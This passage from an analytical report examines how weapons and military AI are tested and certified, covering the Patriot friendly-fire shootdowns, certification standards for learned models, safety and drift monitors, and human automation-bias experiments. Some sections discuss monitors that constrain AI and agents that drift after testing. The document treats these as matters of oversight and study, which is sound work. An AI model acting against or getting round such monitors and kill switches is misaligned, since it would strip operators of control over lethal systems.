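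The computer classified objects by flight path and other features. Its criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they also matched harmless aircraft. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The board could identify this fault because people had written the criteria as explicit rules.

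A system called identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the error. A ground station sends a radio signal, and equipment in a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The Tornado's equipment did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. The Patriot crew also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

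The crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi weapons or false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew also had little other information. The British report describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means apart from its headquarters; the crew launched the missile themselves. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Much of what the crew knew about the aircraft therefore came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

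*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight groups of contributory factors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, also blamed the rules, saying that crews needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if they couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane.

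On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over central Iraq and killed its pilot. This time several people checked the target. One battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, and a command centre labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The command centre ordered the launch after the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to a Central Command summary covered in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

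Two batteries of the same type tracking the same jet may well mistake it for a missile for the same reason, in which case the second report adds very little. Two reports would have been good evidence if the batteries' errors were unrelated. If each then had a 1% chance of making the mistake, both would make it only once in 10,000 times. Central Command's summary didn't explain what had caused the errors.

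The Defense Science Board considered Patriot a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. The system was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust its software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were nine missile engagements in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

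Errors this rare are hard to find by testing. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000, though the rate must have been higher among aircraft that flew near a battery. At that rate, testers would need to observe about 60,000 ordinary flights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Yet friendly aircraft made up 18% of what Patriot engaged, counting only the nine missiles and the two aircraft, because real missiles were so rare.

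Testers could have created the dangerous situation deliberately, for example by having a friendly aircraft with its IFF switched off descend towards a battery that was out of touch with its headquarters and armed only with simulated missiles. Simulating the Hornet case would have required at least two batteries and a command centre. But one of Patriot's initial operational tests had only one flight simulator, so testers could exercise only one battery at a time.

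### Why the gun failed its trials and the others got through

Live firing would have caught the torpedo's faulty exploder, which worked at lower speeds but jammed when the torpedo hit a ship at 46 knots. American law didn't explicitly require tests with live ammunition until 1986, according to POGO. Colonel James Burton of the US Air Force had spent years trying to persuade the army to fire real anti-tank weapons at its Bradley armoured vehicle while it carried fuel and ammunition. But live firing alone would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, because the interceptors flew and exploded as designed.

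An independent tester made a clear difference to the York. Without one, Weinberger would have read only the army's official assessment, which said the gun was significantly better than its predecessor and needed some corrections. Newport, by contrast, assessed its own work. Yet Patriot's errors in Iraq came two decades after Congress created the independent test office, so independence isn't enough. Testers also have to reproduce the conditions of use, which for Patriot included crowded skies, broken IFF equipment and poor communications, as well as incoming missiles.

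Somebody then has to act on the results. Weinberger was prepared to write off $1.8 billion, and in 1984 he had already withheld money for more guns until he could see better tests. Nobody acted as firmly on Patriot's encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that it had never been properly fixed. Part of the Patriot failure therefore happened because the military left a known fault in place, not because of a gap in testing.

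### How often do tests stop a faulty weapon?

These cases don't show how often the checks catch faulty weapons. They are famous because something went badly wrong, while a weapon that officials reject early leaves little public trace. For instance, General Dynamics' rival prototype for the York contest also had numerous shortcomings, but it lost and few people have heard of it.

In the mid-1980s GAO examined several major weapons, including the York, the B-1B bomber and two missiles, and found too little operational testing before production in every case. It also found that the data sheets sent to Congress omitted or misrepresented some test results. The York's late testing was therefore not unusual at the time, but these findings don't show how many weapons were faulty.

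The gun's replacement, the Air Defense Antitank System, had similar trouble. It failed its reliability and availability requirements in an operational test, according to GAO's *Army Acquisition* (1990). The army had overstated the system's availability, partly by excluding some critical test data.

Weapons programmes sometimes go ahead even after faults are found. The army began full production of the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a vehicle that fires artillery rockets, despite known problems with accuracy and reliability. That may have been reasonable, since its reliability was only 1% below the minimum. POGO says the F-35 fighter programme also went ahead although the test office had reported serious deficiencies.

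A useful figure would therefore have to count the faulty weapons that tests found separately from those that were stopped. Suppose tests find serious faults in 30 weapons, and 10 others pass but later show serious faults in combat. The tests found 30 of the 40 faulty weapons, or 75%. If officials fielded 12 of those 30 without repairing them, the checks stopped only 18 of the 40, or 45%, from being fielded with their faults.

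Even complete records would make the tests look better than they were, because faults in a weapon that never sees combat may never be discovered. If the United States had stayed out of the Second World War, the navy might not have learned that the Mark 14 torpedo didn't work.

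## Can a machine-learned component be tested and certified by the same methods?

Engineers usually check aircraft and weapons software against written requirements, but only part of that method works on software that has learned from examples. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could criticise Patriot's classification criteria because people had written them down, whereas a neural network contains no such list of criteria.

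### How engineers check ordinary software

Engineers start with what the system must do and break it into smaller requirements, until each one is precise enough to implement in a few lines of code. They keep a record that links every requirement to its code and its tests. They use it to find requirements that haven't been implemented yet, and code that matches no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for.

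They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The civil aviation standard DO-178C requires more coverage as the consequences of failure get worse. At a middle level, the tests must run every statement in the program. At the top level, for software whose failure could bring down an airliner, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

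Take an invented rule, loosely modelled on Patriot's, that labels an object a missile if it is fast, is descending steeply and doesn't answer the friend-or-foe signal. Four tests meet the top level:

| Fast? | Steep descent? | No reply? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Missile |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not a missile |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not a missile |
| Yes | Yes | No | Not a missile |

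Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, so the saving is small. With ten conditions joined in the same way, 11 tests would be enough instead of 1,024.

Passing these tests shows that the code meets its requirements, which may be wrong. If the rule's limits for speed and angle are so wide that a landing jet falls within them, the code still passes all four tests. But a reviewer can read the limits and object to them, and an engineer who narrows them knows which tests to repeat.

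### What changes when the software learns

Nobody can write a complete requirement for "recognise a tank". Testers can check a requirement that the software find 90% of T-72s in daylight at up to 2 kilometres, but it leaves open whether a burnt-out hull counts, or a tank under a tarpaulin on a transporter, or a T-72 chassis that carries a bridge instead of a gun. In practice, the people who label the training pictures decide such cases, and they may disagree. The network learns from their labels, so the training data becomes part of the specification.

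Tracing code to requirements fails too. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning. Their presentation to American regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the problem. Existing certification assumes that people design software so that others can understand it and trace the source code to the functions it serves. In a learned model, training produces the detailed design as millions of weights, and no engineer can point to the ones that carry out a requirement such as "ignore farm lorries".

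Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is almost meaningless for a neural network. The program multiplies the numbers in a picture by the network's weights and adds up the results, using much the same lines of code for every picture, so a single photograph would run nearly all of them. It would run just as much code if every weight were replaced with a random number, although the network could then no longer recognise anything.

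Testers can't try every input to a neural network. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Ordinary software often has too many possible inputs as well, but testers can tell from its rules which inputs it treats alike. If a rule changes at 300 metres per second, for example, they can test speeds just above and below that. They can't do the same for a network because nobody knows where the boundaries between its labels are.

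Testers can instead divide the operating conditions into categories. Suppose they choose 10 vehicle types, 12 viewing directions, 6 kinds of terrain, 5 kinds of camouflage, 4 kinds of weather, 4 camera heights and 3 times of day. That gives 172,800 combinations. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of conditions with far fewer pictures. It needs at least 120, because each picture shows only one of the 120 pairings of vehicle type and viewing direction. Testing pairs would reveal that a network fails on camouflage netting in snow, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when netting, snow and evening light coincide.

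Retraining can also invalidate earlier test results. When a programmer changes one line of ordinary code, the record of links shows which requirements the change might affect. Retraining a network can alter all its weights at once. Suppose the old and new versions each recognise 90 of the same 100 test pictures. The new version could still fail on 10 pictures that the old one got right, with no change in the overall score. Even repeating the training on the same data can produce a different network, because training usually involves some randomness.

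### Britain's answer: keep the principles and add a monitor

The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air safety regulator, began with a short notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024). It acknowledged that aviation lacked specific standards for certifying AI and promised some "in due course". It said existing assurance methods would remain the most appropriate until then, and that projects that couldn't show compliance should gather evidence through rigorous trials.

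Twenty months later the regulator replaced the promise with more detailed advice, but still set no standard of its own. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) treats AI as conceptually the same as any other way of developing a system, because the developer has to supply enough evidence about the result. But it acknowledges that AI differs significantly in its low-level requirements and how engineers verify them, and that these differences may create safety risks that are hard to quantify.

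The regulator therefore recommends limiting what the AI can do. Early projects should train a model on large, high-quality datasets, freeze it, and use it only within defined operating conditions. They can also add safety monitors, which are conventional programs that restrict the system's behaviour. If a network steers a drone, for example, a monitor could take over whenever the drone flies too low or leaves its permitted area. Engineers can test the monitor by the usual methods because its limits are numerical.

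Monitors are much better at containing flight errors than recognition errors. A monitor can keep a munition inside a set area, but it has no simple rule for telling a launcher from a lorry there. Engineers use the network because they can't write such a rule.

Partial checks are still useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the software nominated 90 real targets and 45 other vehicles. Suppose a monitor measures each object's length and speed, and rejects 80% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones. That would leave about 86 right and 9 wrong nominations, raising the share that are correct from 67% to roughly 90%. The monitor would still accept an inflatable decoy launcher of the right length.

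Systems that keep adjusting their behaviour in use are harder to test and certify. The Military Aviation Authority expects them to bring "significant certification challenges" if they perform safety-related functions, because they may no longer behave as they did when engineers tested them. For uncrewed aircraft, it suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches to make up for the missing evidence, but a manual override is little help once jamming has cut the radio link.

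The notice concerns aviation safety, so it only partly covers inaccurate targeting. It applies to AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. A network that steers a drone towards an object it has recognised arguably influences the flight path, but a program that marks launchers on an officer's screen does not.

### The civil standard is late and narrow

Civil aviation has been working on the same problem since 2019, when SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee. Its first ballot on a draft standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

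The draft would leave the existing rules for aircraft systems in place. Engineers would still analyse what happens if each function fails and use the old software standards for ordinary code. The new standard would apply to the learned model and the data processing around it, and would set requirements for data quality, the training process and measured performance.

The first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen. It also excludes any function whose failure would be worse than "major". In aviation, a major failure may reduce safety margins or injure people, while failures that could kill fall into higher categories. On that scale, software that chooses what a munition hits would fall outside the standard, unless another safeguard kept its mistakes from killing people. The comparison is loose because the scale was designed for aircraft and the people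 aboard them, but the exclusion shows how far the civil experts were prepared to trust their own methods.

They also left information security and human factors out of the first edition. Both matter more in war, where enemies try to fool the software and tired soldiers operate it. In the master's thesis *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) found that military work on certifying machine learning lagged behind civil work. A civil standard would not be enough for military use, because airliners don't have to identify targets, dodge attacks or release weapons.

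### The Pentagon's manual

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, issued on 9 December 2024, deals directly with whether AI works in combat conditions. It covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whichever acquisition pathway they follow. The department, since renamed the Department of War, still listed the manual as current in July 2026, with no recorded changes, in its *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

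Its most useful rule requires testers to hold a second, independent set of test pictures that they never share with the developers. This set can't contain any pictures used in development, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Developers can see the ordinary test set, which may come from the same source as the training pictures. Shaya's radar network would have looked excellent on an ordinary set, but an independent one could have exposed its failure in new scenery if the testers had thought to include some.

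The rule has a loophole because it allows the independent set to consist of artificial pictures. A simulator can produce rare or dangerous situations cheaply, but it may leave out the detail that confuses a network, such as snow on the lens.

Test plans must also include measures such as accuracy, the detection rate and the share of correct nominations, but the manual sets no minimum for any of them. As in the earlier vehicle count, the share of correct nominations will look too good if targets are more common in the test set than in the field.

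A model that scores well on pictures may still perform poorly in the field. The American think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommended revising them as testing goes on. The manual partly addresses this by requiring testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its operators. They must also consider the effects of compressing the model to fit a smaller computer, as engineers might for the imagined munition, so testing only the full-sized model would not be enough.

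The manual treats testing as work that continues after release. Project managers must state in advance what would trigger new tests, and test organisations must make it possible to detect "data drift" in good time. A drift monitor might compare incoming pictures with the training pictures and warn when they start to look different. It can work during a battle because nobody has to identify which labels are wrong, but it can't show whether the unfamiliar pictures are causing errors.

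The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department plans to add them when test methods mature. The manual therefore covers components such as an image recogniser inside Maven, but not the language model that summarises documents for the same officers. The department's web page on *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging", even for developmental tests.

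### An imagined targeting program meets the rules

An American project team has to follow many documents besides a test manual. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the rules for buying software give such a team guidance on AI. Its example is an imagined program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The program has to run near the front, where communications are poor.

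Lugo and Davis took the program through the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway. They divided the work into five areas and looked for instructions in about 20 policy documents. They graded the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, assigned a responsibility or set a trigger for a decision. They graded it "partial" if it was relevant but too vague for different teams to apply consistently, and "absent" if they found nothing meaningful.

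| Area | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Training data | Partial | No required record of the data's origin and versions, and no standard for label quality |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, weights and software |
| Upkeep after release | Partial | No standard criteria for drift or retraining |
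| Human oversight | Partial | No set checkpoint in the pathway |

They also applied the same steps to an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient aircraft routes from known data and fixed rules. The guidance was generally adequate for that program, which suggests that the gaps come from machine learning and not just from vagueness in the pathway.

Testing earned the best grade, but only when the core instructions are read with separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core instructions require a test strategy and favour automated tests. Only the guidance explains how to set a pass mark for software whose accuracy varies with the weather, and how to map the conditions in which it works. A team that overlooks the guidance might write tests suited to the route planner and apply them to the targeting program.

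The missing records would matter most after a mistake. Suppose the program wrongly recommends a strike on a lorry. Without a record of which data and weights went into that release, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software bug, tampering with the training data or a corrupted model from a supplier. The team may also not know which earlier version is safe to restore. Poor records of how people labelled the pictures could make retraining the model impractical.

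The rules support monitoring after release better than they support acting on the results. A White House memorandum that Lugo and Davis included encourages contracts that require performance standards for each new version and continued testing. But none of the documents specifies how much drift is too much. A team might therefore treat a retrained model as a routine update and skip the thorough retesting it needs.

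Lugo and Davis reached these findings on paper, without putting a real program through the process, and they stopped before development began. One of them, who had the necessary experience of defence acquisition, assigned all the grades, so nobody knows whether a second assessor would have agreed. "Explicit" means only that instructions exist. A team could ignore them, or follow them and still field a system that misses half its targets.

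Their list of documents also leaves out the Pentagon's AI test manual, although it was in force when they compiled the list in November 2025. The manual requires project managers to set triggers for retesting and testers to track data and model versions. Including it would probably have strengthened the case on traceability and upkeep, though each project would still have to choose its own drift threshold. The omission may also illustrate their main complaint, since a busy project office could miss an important rule just as two researchers compiling the relevant rules did.

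### Extending the old methods

Lugo and Davis propose keeping the existing process and adding a branch for AI to the software pathway, with a required annex on training data and written conditions that trigger retraining or a return to an earlier version. The British regulator, the civil standards committee and the Pentagon's testers have also chosen to keep the old framework and add to it.

Physical trials can test a machine-learned component because they never depended on being able to read a weapon's design. Admiral Lockwood's net would have shown that a torpedo ran too deep, whatever was steering it. Trials on a range full of launchers and lorries will likewise reveal a poor recogniser, whether its software is learned or written by hand. Such trials have always been better evidence of accuracy than a record linking code to requirements. It would also be unfair to demand exhaustive testing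 of learned software, since the Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible for complex conventional software too.

A frozen network will also normally give the same picture the same label today and next year. Training involves chance, but a finished model is fixed software, and testers can measure its error rates as they would those of any other sensor.

Engineers are also building substitutes for the checks that no longer work. In an approach called learning assurance, they check that the training data covers the intended conditions, document how they trained the model, and verify the model, first after training and again once it is running on the aircraft's computer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversaw a two-year project to find concrete ways of meeting such requirements.

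An engineer can read a written rule and work out what it will do at a speed nobody has tested. Even the extended methods don't make this possible for a network, so good results in rain and in snow don't prove that it will cope with sleet. The evidence applies only to the conditions that testers sampled, and each new camouflage pattern or retrained version requires more evidence.

Extending existing methods is a reasonable strategy for a frozen vehicle recogniser, provided that testers have independent data and the project is willing to pay for repeated trials. Processes designed for hand-written software would miss many of these errors, so Salmon and colleagues' verdict that existing processes are adequate holds only if "existing" includes recent additions such as secret test sets and triggers for retesting. The American manual containing both appeared in the same year as their study.

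### Agents that choose their own steps

The old methods are much harder to apply to AI agents. An agent is a program, often built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. It might query a database, run another program and pass part of the job to a second agent. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

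In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices to ask how much confidence such testing could justify. They found eight assumptions behind the practices. Testers assume, for example, that they can define the system's inputs and the range of its behaviour, that it will behave consistently between runs and keep the same goals, and that a person can supervise it. The properties that make agents useful weaken all eight assumptions.

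Suppose an agent has to find rocket launchers near a bridge. On Monday it searches drone video. On Tuesday it first reads an old intelligence report, which changes where it looks in the video. Testing each step separately won't reveal the combined result, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. If the agent also stores which suggestions officers rejected, by Friday it will differ slightly from the system that passed the test, even though nobody has updated it. An agent may also start using a tool that someone connected after the trials ended.

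Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into claims about it, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in use. They locate the weakness in the argument, which could fail even if the usual test reports look complete. For example, a hundred successful runs are evidence, but they don't justify confidence in an agent whose tools and memories have since changed.

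The researchers think the evidence can't support a broad claim that an agent is reliable, but that narrower claims are possible if methods mature. For the launcher search, testers might try to show that the agent stays within a defined mission, that ordinary code blocks certain actions, and that its results vary by a known amount from run to run. They would also judge the whole sequence of steps, since an agent can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. Some evidence could come only from monitoring the agent in use, so approval would have to be renewed as conditions change. It might lapse, for instance, when someone connects a new database.

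They reviewed published practices and excluded classical machine learning, so their conclusions don't apply to a frozen vehicle recogniser. They also did not assess whether people can supervise agents effectively, which would require experiments with human operators as well as software tests.

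## Would human factors work expose a system whose errors its operators cannot correct?

The usual argument for using an imperfect targeting program is that an officer will reject its mistakes. Human factors integration, which Americans call human systems integration, is the work of fitting a system to its operators, from the first requirements until the system leaves service. It should show whether officers can reject those mistakes.

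A system's design may give operators no chance to correct an error, for example because the radio link has failed or the screen leaves out the evidence they need. Operators may also have the evidence and still accept the machine's wrong answer because they are hurried or used to it being right. Specialists can often find these design problems by reviewing the system on paper, but they need experiments to learn how often people accept wrong answers.

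### From task analysis to training

The US Department of Defense's web page *Human Systems Integration* divides the work into seven areas, including equipment design, staffing, training and safety. For the imagined program that marks suspected launchers on an officer's screen, the work would begin before anyone designs the screen. In task analysis, analysts break the officer's job into steps and note what the officer must know at each step, where that information comes from and how long the step takes. To tell a launcher from a lorry, the officer might need to zoom in, compare a second sensor's picture and check a map of civilian sites. If the planned screen shows only a cropped picture and the word "launcher", the analysts have found a serious fault at little cost.

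Human factors specialists can also work out how many people are needed to check the system's target nominations. If each check takes 10 minutes and the army expects 1,000 nominations a day, the checks take 167 hours a day, which requires 14 officers on 12-hour shifts. If the headquarters has only three officers, they have about two minutes for each nomination.

Task analysis can also reveal that an operator has no control just before a weapon hits. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an imagined soldier who flies an explosive drone at enemy armoured vehicles. She selects a vehicle and switches on the autonomous mode, but the video cuts out when the drone is still several hundred metres away. The drone hits the vehicle, but she knows this only because a teammate is watching through another drone. If the software had switched to a different vehicle,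 she could not have stopped it.

Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, during its inquiry *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), that designers can counter over-reliance by having the screen alert the operator when the machine is uncertain or detects something that was missing from its training data. The operator then gradually learns when to step in. This works only if the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty is sound. The US Air Force program that implied 90% confidence when it was about 25% accurate would have reassured its operators when they needed a warning.

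Once there is a prototype, specialists measure workload by timing users, counting the tasks they drop and asking them how hard the work was. They then run trials with representative officers. Instructors use the results in training, so that officers learn, for example, that the software confuses lorries with launchers in snow.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, describe a method for finding failures in the interaction between people and AI early in a design. Analysts draw the person's activities and the machine's side by side and mark each point where information passes between them. At each point they ask a set list of questions, such as whether a small change in the machine's input changes its answer, how the machine behaves at the edge of its operating conditions, and whether the person will use the answer as the designer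 intended. They then trace each failure to its causes and effects.

Their example is an imagined air traffic control program that suggests a landing order. If the controller can't understand a suggestion in time, they may ignore it or follow it anyway. An officer faced with a puzzling launcher label has the same two options, and following a wrong label could kill a lorry driver. Like the Broken Links method described earlier, this analysis identifies possible failures without measuring how often they happen. Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching operators for unusual patterns of acceptance once the system is in use. An officer who has approved 200 nominations in a row may have stopped checking them.

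### Standards for the work, few for the result

The main US rule, DoD Instruction 5000.95, requires a programme's manager to plan for and carry out human systems integration from early on, according to *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers. *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023) adds frequent checks with end users "under defined operational conditions". For contractors, SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) provides a list of the necessary work from design to disposal, which each project can tailor. A briefing by Risser and Lacson (2015) also lists two older military standards, MIL-STD-46855 for human engineering work and MIL-STD-1472 for equipment design.

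The UK Ministry of Defence's mandatory policy on human factors is in *JSP 912 Part 1*. The companion guidance, *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), says that nothing in it should discourage "the application of sheer common sense". The ministry's Defence Standard 00-251 applies to all its projects that involve people. One part, *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2016), sets out the work suppliers must do from the assessment phase onwards. Another part supplies human factors requirements for projects to include in their specifications and explains how to demonstrate compliance.

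MIL-STD-1472 comes closest to setting pass marks, because an inspector can check whether a label is legible or a button is within reach. The other documents mainly prescribe a process. Each project decides for itself whether to limit how often its operators may approve a wrong target, and it can comply without setting a limit.

The official measures of success may also leave out targeting errors. The US Department of Defense (2023) described a requirements system in which human systems integration fed into two key performance parameters, force protection and survivability. Both concern the safety of a country's own troops, so a program could do well on both even if its officers approved strikes on farm lorries.

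### Experiments with wrong advice

The most relevant recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

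When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. In the model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's. The raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower only because they are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

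For targeting, even the 8% understates how often operators would miss the AI's errors, because it counts only cadets who gave up a correct answer. It leaves out those who misidentified the aircraft themselves and then saw the AI agree with them. Those cadets showed no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, but in a headquarters they would still have approved the wrong target.

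The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of trials) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). That is sensible if the description is accurate, but it means a good test record can make officers less likely to question the remaining errors.

People did much worse when they had less time and a poorer view. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people wore virtual reality headsets and watched the ground from a simulated drone. A red marker meant the AI had identified a target, and a blue one meant it hadn't. Participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. In dim light they were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 43.5% of the time when the marker was wrong, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

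Adding more people didn't help. A majority vote of eight participants was right 42.6% of the time, because the same false marker had misled most of the group. The two Patriot batteries that both reported a navy jet as a missile are a similar case. Confidence was a poor guide too, since even participants who felt very sure were right only about 58% of the time. When participants answered wrongly, their brain activity still differed between targets and non-targets, which suggests that many had seen the object well enough but deferred to the marker.

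Their later paper, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), reported that accuracy was 50.2% when a wrong marker appeared at once and 61.1% when it appeared after a delay. When the marker was right, accuracy was 87% and 90% respectively. A delay may help because people form their own view first, but the delayed AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Both papers report 17 participants with the same average age and the same ethics approval, so they probably describe the same people. The groups existed only in a computer simulation that combined separate answers.

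An earlier experiment had shown that people readily defer when they are unsure. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as hostile or civilian. They then showed one picture again without its symbol. Participants had to recall whether the place was hostile or civilian, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random half the time.

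In the laboratory, 135 people reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. Online, 423 people did so in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong. But the task was mainly a test of memory, and Holbrook and colleagues stressed that it did not imitate real military procedure. The picture stayed on the screen but no longer showed whether the place was hostile or civilian, so participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memory. An officer can usually look for evidence in the picture, though one working from an old target list may be in much the same position.

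### People who corrected or ignored the machine

The evidence for automation bias is much weaker when specialists do work that resembles their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on such work. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake.

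*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a program that helps people check whether a court should rule against a defendant who never responded. The reviewers relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost through its mistakes. Reviewers who can compare a recommendation with the case documents are much more likely to find an error than someone who sees a coloured marker for 2.5 seconds.

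People can also trust a machine too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training operators simply to doubt the machine could therefore lead to other mistaken strikes.

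Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates the groups' distrust. They counted a rejection whenever a participant received correct advice and did not switch answers. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if every easy trial with AI advice were included (236 people × 5 × 4/9). The 45% therefore seems to include many people whose first answer was already right and matched the AI's.

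These results are consistent with the drone experiments. How many errors people catch depends on how much time and evidence they have, how well they know the task and how often the machine has been right before. A human factors trial will reveal a weak safeguard only if it reproduces these conditions of real use.

### What haste does to the safeguard

Suppose a program makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of the correct ones, which leaves 855. At an unhurried pace they catch half of the wrong ones, but in a hurry they catch only a tenth:

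| Review | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Unhurried | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Hurried | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |

In general, if *w* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch and *r* the share of correct ones that they reject, then

share of approved targets that are wrong = *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)].

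If *c* equals *r*, reviewers reject the same share of wrong nominations as of correct ones, and the proportion of strikes that hit the wrong target is still *w*. Their review reduces the number of strikes but improves accuracy no more than rejecting nominations at random would. Hurried reviewers who catch 10% of the wrong nominations and reject 5% of the correct ones do only slightly better.

An unhurried trial would therefore overstate the value of the safeguard. In the trial, 5.5% of approved targets would be wrong, compared with 9.5% in a hurried campaign. Wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations would rise from 50 to 90 with the same software.

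The catch rate of a tenth is an invented worst case. Baker and colleagues' participants still answered correctly on about 44% of wrong markers in 2.5 seconds. At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, 6.2% of approved targets would be wrong. But they worked in eight-minute blocks, not through a night shift, and the object was in front of them. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a harder situation, in which a fighter pilot in combat also has to check a drone's target list and may overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly included in it. If reviewers see only the same outdated record as the software, as may have happened at Minab, they could catch none of the errors, however long they had.

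The error rate in a trial matters as well as the pace. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people miss more errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If one nomination in ten is wrong during a trial but only one in a hundred is wrong in service, reviewers may be more alert in the trial than in service. At the rate seen in service, a trial of 1,000 nominations would contain only 10 errors, so testers would need a long trial or many reviewers to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

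Accurate software is still a reasonable purchase. If 20 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong and complacent reviewers caught two of them, 1.9% of approved targets would be wrong, compared with 5.5% when alert reviewers use the worse program.

### Are the established methods enough?

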